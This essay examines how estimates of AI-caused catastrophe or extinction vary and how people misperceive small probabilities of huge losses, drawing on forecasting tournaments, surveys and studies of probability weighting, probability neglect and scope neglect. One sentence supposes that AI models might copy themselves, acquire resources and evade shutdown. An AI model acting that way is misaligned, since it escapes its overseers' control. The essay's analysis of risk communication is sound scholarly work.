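# Communicating small probabilities of catastrophic AI outcomes to policymakers and publics

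## The probabilities at issue and what good communication would achieve

Risk communication is the study of how to tell people about dangers in ways that help them think and decide. Most of the research concerns medicine, insurance, natural disasters and the climate. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and more difficult case. Some AI developers and researchers believe the technology could kill everyone, and many of them have estimated the probability. Legislators and voters now encounter these estimates in hearings and news stories. Most of them have no statistical training, and often nobody explains what the estimates refer to.

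Estimates also vary widely. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, put the probability of an AI disaster of this kind by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave one chance in three that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Turner's number is more than a million times Thorstad's. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), an informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The term had spread beyond the field by September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called it "a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people".

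### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Part of the gap comes from people answering different questions. Extinction means the death of all, or nearly all, humans. A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. In the main forecasting tournament on the subject, the organisers set the threshold at 10% of the world's population within five years. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, which could leave more than 7 billion survivors.

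*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Karger gave the figures for disasters from any cause, including AI. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice theirs for catastrophe.

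Forecasts also change when the threshold for harm is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Someone who hears that "experts expect an AI disaster" may mistake an accurate report of that answer for a forecast of extinction.

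Deadlines matter as much. The probability that an event happens by 2100 includes the probability that it happens by 2030, so it must be equal or larger. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a nearly four-thousandfold rise for the same event. The AI experts' medians for those years were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

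Karger described a follow-up project in which the time frame explained much of the disagreement about AI risk. The institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss of half the human population, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The wider definition must explain some of that narrowing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time frame. Still, a listener who hears only "0.1%" would assume these sceptics think AI is safe, when many of them think the danger is further away.

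Many estimates also hold only if something else happens first, such as rapid technical progress or the absence of regulation. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
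|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts, asked about the same event, gave probabilities that differ by a factor of 125 from one corner of this table to the other. To get a single unconditional probability, a forecaster has to weight the estimate for each scenario by how likely that scenario is. Suppose these two scenarios were the only possibilities. Someone who gives them equal odds and accepts the 2100 column gets 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. Someone who accepts the same column but gives rapid progress one chance in ten gets 2.8%. Their figures differ by about a factor of two even though they agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be.

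Public statements seldom spell any of this out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction: above 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the time frames and conditions differ, readers can't rank the three by pessimism from the percentages alone.

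### What experts estimate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most careful attempt so far to test whether argument would bring forecasts closer together. In 2022 the institute recruited 169 experts and superforecasters and gave them 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and then spent four months discussing them, with incentives to share their best arguments. At the end, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a ratio of about eight to one. Answers within each group varied by several orders of magnitude, and a few superforecasters entered exactly zero.

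Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They think this looks less like methodical weighing of evidence than like a search for confirmation when a wrong forecast is unlikely to cause embarrassment. They cite the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. That reading is a little harsh, because people can disagree about the long run without avoiding the evidence. In the 22-person follow-up, participants spent about 50 to 100 hours on the question and, in Karger's judgement, understood each other's arguments well. Yet the best short-term test they could devise would have closed only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. Karger concluded that the two camps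 had different long-run expectations and different views of how fragile the world is.

The results so far also don't show which camp to believe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had come due and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while the experts had given 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with a person's estimate of long-run risk. The misses on AI are a good reason to discount the superforecasters'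 expectation of slow progress, but they don't settle the camps' disagreement over whether fast progress would kill people.

The 2022 medians are out of date because participants gave them before the release of ChatGPT. Later surveys were larger but used looser questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question sets no deadline, and disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but lose control of their affairs, so the 5% is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%.

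In the same work, the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted question with the word "unimpeded" added, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, answered more than two years later, and picked from bands instead of writing a number, so nobody can tell how much of the tenfold difference is due to the added condition.

Some researchers decline to take part in such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the 5% figure is too high to represent the field.

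In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. This 3% is a share of researchers, whereas the tournament's 3% is a probability. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may well worry more about disinformation next year.

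Opinion may have shifted since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A person could hold that policy preference whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 30%, so the result gives little information about the odds.

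The low estimates come from individuals, including Thorstad and Yann LeCun. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid, which would mean well under one in a million this century. Other sceptics refuse to give a figure because they think nothing solid could support one, so their views aren't included in any average.

People therefore disagree about whether the probability is "small". Thorstad considers it negligible, the median superforecaster in 2022 considered it small, and Turner does not consider it small at all. Even people who agree on 3% can disagree about the word, because 3% is a low chance of rain but a high chance of dying in a routine operation. An official who opens a briefing with "although this is very unlikely" takes a side in this disagreement before giving any number.

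### What kind of number this is

Every figure above is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that an event will happen. A person whose subjective probability is 0.4% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing one of 4 marked balls from a bag of 1,000. These figures differ from a measured rate, such as an insurer's report that 4 in 1,000 houses in a district flood each year, because the insurer can count flooded houses, while there are no past extinctions by AI to count.

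*Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) collects such figures and lists reasons to distrust them. There are no past cases to learn from, many of the estimates are quick guesses, it is often unclear what the person was estimating, and people who study extinction for a living are likely to be more pessimistic than average to begin with. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. In a separate survey of the public, the tournament team found that the form of the question alone can change an answer by orders of magnitude.

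Subjective probabilities must still follow the rules of probability, so someone who gives extinction a higher chance than catastrophe, or gives an outcome a higher chance by 2050 than by 2100, has made a mistake that others can point out. Evidence can also change these probabilities by a definite amount. The sceptics in the 22-person project said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But no one can check a single 0.4% forecast against events, because that would take hundreds of comparable forecasts and extinction can happen only once.

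### Expected loss

Decision-makers often combine the probability of a loss with its size by multiplying the two. The result is the expected loss. Take 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. It equals 4 in 1,000, which is a frequency format (a count out of a fixed total), and it equals 1 in 250, which is a 1-in-X format (a 1 on top and a denominator that changes with the risk). For extinction, with 8 billion people alive:

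0.004 × 8,000,000,000 = 32,000,000 expected deaths

If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, the AI experts' 3% probability would imply 240 million expected deaths, and Thorstad's 1 in 5 million would imply 1,600. A probability that sounds trivial can therefore matter a great deal, and the disagreement between these estimates, a factor of 150,000, is too large to ignore.

Expected loss omits important differences between risks. The 32 million is an average over the 1,000 possible futures. In 996 of them nobody dies this way, and in the other 4 everybody does. A 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills exactly 800 million people has the same expected loss, and so does an event that is certain to kill 32 million, but most people would not regard the three as equally bad. The last two would leave survivors who could rebuild and have children. Extinction would leave no one, and the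 32 million counts only people alive today, not the later generations who would never be born.

The figure also doesn't show how confident anyone is in the probability. One adviser is confident that the risk is 0.4%, while another thinks it is either nearly zero or 0.8% and cannot tell which. Both report 32 million, but the second has much more reason to pay for research before acting.

An estimate of the risk can't guide a decision without an estimate of how much the proposed action would change that risk. A safety rule that lowered the probability from 0.4% to 0.3% would save 8 million lives in expectation, but a rule that left it unchanged would save none, however large the original risk. The decision should also account for the rule's cost and any benefits of AI it delays.

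### How to tell whether communication has worked

Experimenters usually compare formats by showing randomly chosen groups the same risk in different forms and then measuring what people understand, feel and choose. Most of these experiments are about medical or environmental risks, and few are about AI. They measure success in several ways, and a format that does well on one measure may do worse on another.

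Comprehension is the easiest to score because the questions have right answers. A test can check whether readers can convert 0.4% into a number of cases in 1,000, and whether they know that 1 in 250 is a bigger risk than 1 in 400. For AI, a fair test would also check whether readers know that the figure is somebody's judgement, which event it refers to, and by when that event would happen.

A response is sensitive if it changes when the number does. To test this, an experimenter shows one group 0.4% and another 4%, then compares their average answers. If the averages match, the number didn't influence what people thought, even though no individual answer is wrong. Using separate groups makes the test strict, because anyone who sees both figures can tell that 4% should get a stronger response.

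Calibrated worry rises and falls with the risk, without panic or dismissal. Researchers can compare people's worry about a disease with its death rate if that rate is known, but there is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe. For AI, they can check only whether a person's worry fits the probability that person has read or believes, and whether it fits their worry about other dangers.

Readers trust a source when they think it is honest and competent. Trust is a doubtful goal on its own, because a speaker who hides disagreement among experts may be trusted more than one who admits it.

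The last test is whether action is proportionate, meaning that support for a measure, or the money and official time spent on it, grows with the risk and suits the measure's cost and effect. People who agree on a probability can still reasonably disagree about what to do, because they set different thresholds for action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* summarises the institute's 2026 survey of national security leaders. Respondents compared the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, and 61% put the probability at or above that threshold. Their answers combine a belief about the probability with a judgement about acceptable risk, and a better account of the probability could change only the belief.

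Which tests count depends on whether the aim is to inform or to persuade. Informing succeeds when readers' beliefs fit the evidence, whether that means an overanxious reader calms down or a complacent one starts to pay attention. Persuading starts from a chosen conclusion, such as support for or opposition to a pause in AI development, and succeeds when people move towards it. Both aims are legitimate, and campaigners who believe their own numbers may see little difference between them. An experiment can distinguish them by varying the stated probability. For example, a film about the last day of humanity might raise support for regulation equally among viewers who read that the risk was 0.004% and viewers who read that it was 4%. The film would have persuaded people, but it would have failed the sensitivity test for informing them because their support did not change with a thousandfold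 difference in the risk.

A format can also do well on one test and poorly on another in less dramatic ways. A reader may repeat "1 in 250" accurately without any sense of whether that is a lot. "32 million expected deaths" conveys size immediately, but some readers will take it as a forecast that 32 million people will die, so it may increase concern while lowering comprehension. Giving the full range of expert opinion is most honest when experts disagree this much, but it may leave a minister less sure what to do than a single median would.

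## How people weigh small probabilities and very large losses

Decades of experiments show that most people do not judge dangers by expected loss. Their concern does not rise in proportion to either a danger's probability or the number of people it would kill. They also err in opposite directions when told of the same unlikely loss, with some paying many times the expected loss to avoid it and others paying nothing. Most of this evidence comes from gambles, property insurance and pollution, so applying it to AI means extrapolating from losses of a few dollars to the death of everyone.

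### How a stated probability becomes a decision weight

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a widely used account of how people choose between gambles. On this account people act as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight:

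w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight, and g is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat lower, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For losses, the median participant's g was 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042. The bottom is (0.042 + 0.993)^(1/0.69), or about 1.05. Dividing gives about 0.04, so a person who follows the formula treats a 1% chance as if it were roughly 4%. The same steps give the other rows.

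| Stated probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 3% (AI experts' median for extinction by AI) | 8.1% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.4% (about the superforecasters' median) | 2.2% | 5.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad's estimate) | 0.0024% | about 120 |

The formula inflates smaller probabilities proportionally more, which reduces the ratio between estimates. The experts' 3% is 7.5 times the forecasters' 0.4%, but the weight for 3% is less than four times the weight for 0.4%. Someone who weighs probabilities this way still notices the difference between the two groups' estimates, but less than they should.

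To estimate g, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a series of sure gains or losses, and the student's choices narrowed down the sure amount they considered equal to the gamble. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4, as bad as losing $14 for certain.

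The students never saw a probability below 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed only that the formula fit between 5% and 95%. Every row of the table except the first is outside that range, and the last three are below the smallest probability the students judged. The formula is a reasonable guide to the direction of the error for a 3% risk, but applying it to a 0.01% risk is extrapolation.

Real purchases also provide some evidence that people overweight small probabilities. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012) found substantial overweighting in customers' choices of insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this happens because people judge an option by imagining how it might turn out, and extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability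 warrants. On this account, extinction should weigh heavily on anyone who considers it at all.

### Why many people treat a small risk as zero

Many people ignore very small probabilities, and the formula can't describe them because it gives every probability above zero a weight above zero. For very small probabilities the weight is close to p^0.69, so the ratio of weight to probability is about p^(−0.31), which grows without limit as p shrinks. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that this implies people should insure fully against any loss that is unlikely enough, even at a bad price. The formula predicts that an insurer charging ten times the expected loss would find few customers when the probability of loss is 1%, where the weight is four times too high, and many when it is 1 in 5 million, where the weight is 120 times too high. In practice,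 many people leave the rarest disasters uninsured.

Laboratory auctions show most clearly how people split over unlikely losses. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The experimenters then raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds, and the bids still formed these two clusters at the end.

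The split persists when the stakes are higher. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) used large sums of money and very small probabilities, and again many people would pay nothing while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. An earlier experiment, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), found that how concerned a person felt predicted which group they fell into, but their judgement of the probability did not. If this carries over to AI, two voters could both accept the 0.4% figure and still fall into opposite groups, and teaching everyone the figure would not end the split.

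Average willingness to pay for insurance can hide large differences between people. Mankaï, Marchand and Le (2024), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, combined 38 studies of insurance against property and natural-hazard losses with a probability of 5% or less. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss. If 60 people in 100 paid nothing and the other 40 paid 2.2 times the expected loss, the average would be almost the same, at 88%, even though no one paid close to that amount. The average also varied across the estimates in these studies. It was below the expected loss in about 71% of them and more than double the expected loss in about 14%.

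Much of that disagreement was related to whether the study was a survey or an experiment. Payments averaged 64% of the expected loss in surveys, which mostly asked about real hazards such as floods and crop damage, and 146% in experiments. Mankaï and colleagues also found that people offered less relative to the expected loss when researchers did not tell them the probability. When researchers did state it, people offered relatively more for smaller probabilities, as the weighting formula predicts. The studies also differed in country, income and much else, so these comparisons can't prove that stating the probability caused the difference. They do suggest that people who dismiss a risk have often not been told its probability.

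Researchers have offered several explanations for the zeros. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and suggests that people refuse to protect themselves when a probability falls below some threshold. Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 theory also allowed for this. It began with an editing phase in which people discard extremely unlikely events before they weigh anything, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) point out in *Composite Prospect Theory*. The 1992 version has no such phase. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer an explanation in which people may be acting sensibly, because finding out the odds of a rare event takes time and effort and may not be worth it.

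The idea that people ignore probabilities below some threshold has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008), in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, tried to remove the confounding factors in earlier experiments. They varied the probability of a loss while holding the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant, and people bought more insurance against the rarer losses. If that result is right, a low probability is not enough to make people dismiss a danger, and something else must also keep homeowners from insuring against floods, such as the effort of finding out the odds. Stating the odds is enough for people who never looked them up, but people who have dismissed 0.4% as too small to bother with need help to see how large it is.

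### Odds from a description and odds from experience

How people learn about a risk affects how much weight they give it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, contrasted decisions from description, as when a patient reads the leaflet in a medicine box, with decisions from experience, as when a pedestrian crosses a busy street. In their experiment, one group read the odds of each gamble. Another group pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see the outcomes, then made one real choice.

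In one problem, people could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes by pressing buttons. Those who read the odds acted as if the rare loss were more likely than it was, while those who sampled acted as if it were less likely.

Part of the reason is that people often never see the rare loss. Samplers typically stopped after about 15 presses across the two buttons. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), and naturally behaves as if it were not there. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the gap, without a new theory of how people weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*,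 argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute has limited importance for communicators, because real people do have small samples, and nobody's sample includes human extinction.

Description and experience may have opposite effects on how people weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, people can learn its probability only from someone else's estimate, which would lead them to overweight it. But more than a billion people now use AI, and their experience with it doesn't include the death of a large share of humanity. Each use that ends without a disaster is like a safe result in an experiment where people learn the odds by pressing a button, and may lead them to underweight the risk.

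The closest experimental match is therefore one in which people are told the odds and also see outcomes. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015), 89 students each made 200 choices from a grid of cells divided into a safe area and a risky area. A choice in the safe area usually cost 2 pennies. A choice in the risky area usually cost 1 penny but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200 pennies. The expected losses were about the same, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. Some students also received regular summaries of the latest outcomes in all 130 cells of each area. Although these summaries often included the rare loss, students who received them chose the risky area 34% more often than students who saw only their own results.

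The experimenters' explanation is that people attend to how often an option comes out ahead. In nearly every summary, the great majority of risky cells had done better than the safe ones. If officials react similarly, a regulator who reads monthly reports of thousands of AI systems operating normally, with one serious incident among them, may become less cautious, even if each report gives the estimated probability of catastrophe at the top. This extrapolates far from a game played for pennies, but the prediction is specific enough to test.

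Years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence of safety than they feel. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% at the higher figure (0.99^10) and 99% at the lower (0.999^10), so after ten such years the official should still give the higher figure a 48% chance of being right, down from 50%. This assumes the danger stays constant. If later systems are more capable and more dangerous, the early years are even weaker evidence.

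Vivid memories also affect how people respond to risk. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then steadily declines as memories fade. People have no memories of extinction by AI, though films and smaller incidents may have a similar effect.

### Strong feelings and neglected odds

Sunstein, a legal scholar, used the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to react to how bad an outcome is while taking little account of how likely it is. His main evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), which *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes in detail. Some participants imagined taking part in a study with a 1% chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined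 a 99% chance. The median person would pay $7 to avoid the 1% chance and $10 to avoid the 99% chance, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment by less than half. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much at 99% as at 1%.

Prospect theory does not predict this. In the theory's 1992 formula, a 99% chance has about 24 times the weight of a 1% chance. If payments were proportional to these weights, people who offered $10 when the chance was 99% would have offered about 42 cents when it was 1%.

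Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and half the students also read a description of the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. At Harvard, students who didn't read the description would pay an average of $241 to remove the larger risk and $59 to remove the smaller one. Those who read it would pay $250 and $211. The description told students almost nothing new about cancer, but it nearly erased the effect of the tenfold difference in risk. Each group had fewer than 20 students, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser say the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

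Anger may work in the same way as fear. In an experiment by Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and William Hallman (1998), people saw radiation from nuclear waste as a greater threat than radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements, and were more determined to act on it, even when the risk and the consequences were identical. This difference was almost as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold change in the risk. AI resembles nuclear waste in that companies create the danger and other people bear it.

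Sunstein argued that if a frightening story makes voters insensitive to probability, they will demand regulation however unlikely the danger is, and governments may spend heavily for little gain. Politicians and campaigners can exploit this, whether or not the problem deserves attention. He also recognized that people who neglect probability may treat a substantial risk as nonexistent. To reduce overreaction, he proposed showing people what they would give up for a precaution, because this makes them more attentive to the odds. For example, he cited an unpublished study in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and wait less time to reduce the small risk of an air disaster.

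There are good reasons to doubt that emotion is the whole explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that the important difference between the shock and the $20 penalty is that the penalty is already a number. People can easily estimate 1% of $20, but a shock has no obvious price, so they may judge a 1% chance of one by how much they dislike shocks. If they are right, people would neglect the probability of extinction as much after a calm description as after a terrifying one, because extinction has no obvious price either. Outside the laboratory, people also seem to consider probability when deciding what to worry about. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, asked experts and laypeople about a range of risks and found that worry largely explained how much action people wanted, but worry itself depended heavily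 on how probable they thought the risk was.

A different objection is that fear is itself a harm, and people may reasonably pay to avoid it. Someone whose answers match both medians in the shock experiment could be willing to pay D to avoid the dread of waiting, whatever the odds, and S to avoid a certain shock. Then D + 0.01 × S = $7 and D + 0.99 × S = $10, which gives about $3.06 for the shock and $6.97 for the dread, with the probability fully taken into account. Sunstein himself notes that some people refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane, and he and Zeckhauser accept that reassurance has value. They give the example of the sound of mounted police at night, which calms residents even if patrol cars are better at catching criminals.

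The calculation doesn't resolve the puzzle, because a person who feels the same dread at 1% as at 99% is still insensitive to the odds. It does show that a government can't dismiss public fear of AI as a harmless error. But officials mislead the public if they present a measure as protection when it lowers fear and leaves the danger unchanged. Reassurance can also fail. In research that Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite, people who discussed an unlikely danger became more concerned even when most of what they heard was trustworthy assurance that the risk was tiny, apparently because the discussion helped them picture it.

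Ignoring the odds can also make sense when nobody knows them. Sunstein makes this exception in a footnote, where he says that people who can't assign probabilities may do well to concentrate on the worst case. Under the rule he has in mind, maximin, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differ so widely that a voter could fairly claim to be unable to assign one.

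Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is a poor guide for AI. If the worst result of building advanced AI is extinction, and the worst result of refusing to build it is extinction by a pandemic that AI could have stopped, the rule gives a tie. Breaking the tie by judging one of these far less likely requires probabilities, which maximin ignores. The odds are also not completely unknown. Someone who considers the arguments and puts the risk somewhere between 0.1% and 10% has only a vague probability, but it is enough to rank AI above some dangers and below others.

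### Large death tolls

People have to grasp the size of a possible loss as well as its probability. Economists call it scope neglect when people value preventing a harm almost equally whether it is small or many times larger. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. Groups told that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year gave average answers of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Kahneman later suggested that respondents had pictured a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and based their answers on how that image made them feel.

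Critics found serious faults in the bird study's method. The researchers approached shoppers in malls and gave them a form to fill in alone, which invites quick answers. The form also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a respondent who cared about the species more than about individual birds could reasonably see three small numbers of similar importance. Richard Carson, an economist who reviewed such surveys in 1997, reported that in most of those that tested for scope, people paid more for larger benefits. The bird study is therefore an extreme case. The finding that payments rise much less than the benefit has held up better.

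People respond to human deaths in a similar way. Each additional death adds less to their concern than the one before, which the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many lives for the same money. In another of their experiments, people were keener to support a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than one that would save the same number in a camp of 250,000.

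Slovic's explanation is that concern depends on feeling, and that people feel for individuals they can picture. They can't picture anyone from a figure such as 32 million expected deaths, which is why charities prefer to show one child, a tactic campaigners have borrowed for AI. If he is right, people would respond only weakly to the difference between 800 million deaths and 8 billion.

The refugee experiment allows a different prediction, that an audience numb to "800 million" may be less numb to "everyone". Participants cared about the share of people they could save, and a programme that prevents extinction saves the largest possible share. Laboratory studies of numbing don't settle this, because the groups at risk in them were always part of a larger population that would survive.

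### How bad people think extinction would be

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise last many millions of years.

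In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison, with a disaster that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no disaster, the disaster, and extinction. They then said which step was worse, from no disaster to the disaster or from the disaster to extinction. Those who chose the second step judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Different groups read different versions of the story.

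| What participants compared | Share who judged extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A disaster kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% |
| A disaster kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% |
| A virus sterilises 80% or 100% of people and kills nobody | 47% |
| The first story, with a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | about 50% |
| The first story, with the promise of a very long and near-perfect future if humanity survives | about 77% |

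Most participants in the same paper said that humanity should prevent extinction, so the 23% does not mean that people are indifferent to it. The other 77% did not make a mistake either. The first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only the deaths of people alive now should call the first step worse. The zebra and sterilisation results support this reading. When the story contained less human death and suffering, about twice as many people noticed that the last step ends a species.

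The last two rows are harder to interpret. The reminder told participants which consideration to think about, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The near-perfect future shifted opinion the most, but nobody can promise one. Still, these rows show that many people change their answer when they think about the long term, and that by default they don't think about it.

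People who take human extinction seriously do not necessarily make it their top priority. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that the median American respondent gave human extinction from any cause a 5% chance this century and wanted society to spend much more on preventing it. But respondents thought the probability would have to reach about 30% before prevention should become the highest priority, and arguments did little to change their views. An expected-loss calculation would put the threshold far lower. Even an audience that understands a 3% estimate will therefore probably not treat it as an emergency.

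### Where the advice to communicators conflicts

The same audience contains people who dismiss the risk and people who already exaggerate it. Making the probability look bigger, for instance by comparing it with a familiar danger, may get the first group to notice it but may also alarm the second group further. An average would not show which group had changed. In the earlier example of 100 people, 60 pay nothing and 40 pay 2.2 times the expected loss. A message that doubled everyone's payment would raise the average from 88% to 176% of the expected loss, but the 60 would still pay nothing. Tests of AI messages should therefore report how many people still treat the probability as zero.

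Research on how people judge risk from experience supports stating the probability outright, because people who rely on their own uneventful use of AI will tend to underweight the danger. The grid experiment suggests that people may still discount a stated probability after repeated good news. A safety institute can't honestly withhold that news, but it can report alongside it how many years without a catastrophe one would expect even if the danger were real.

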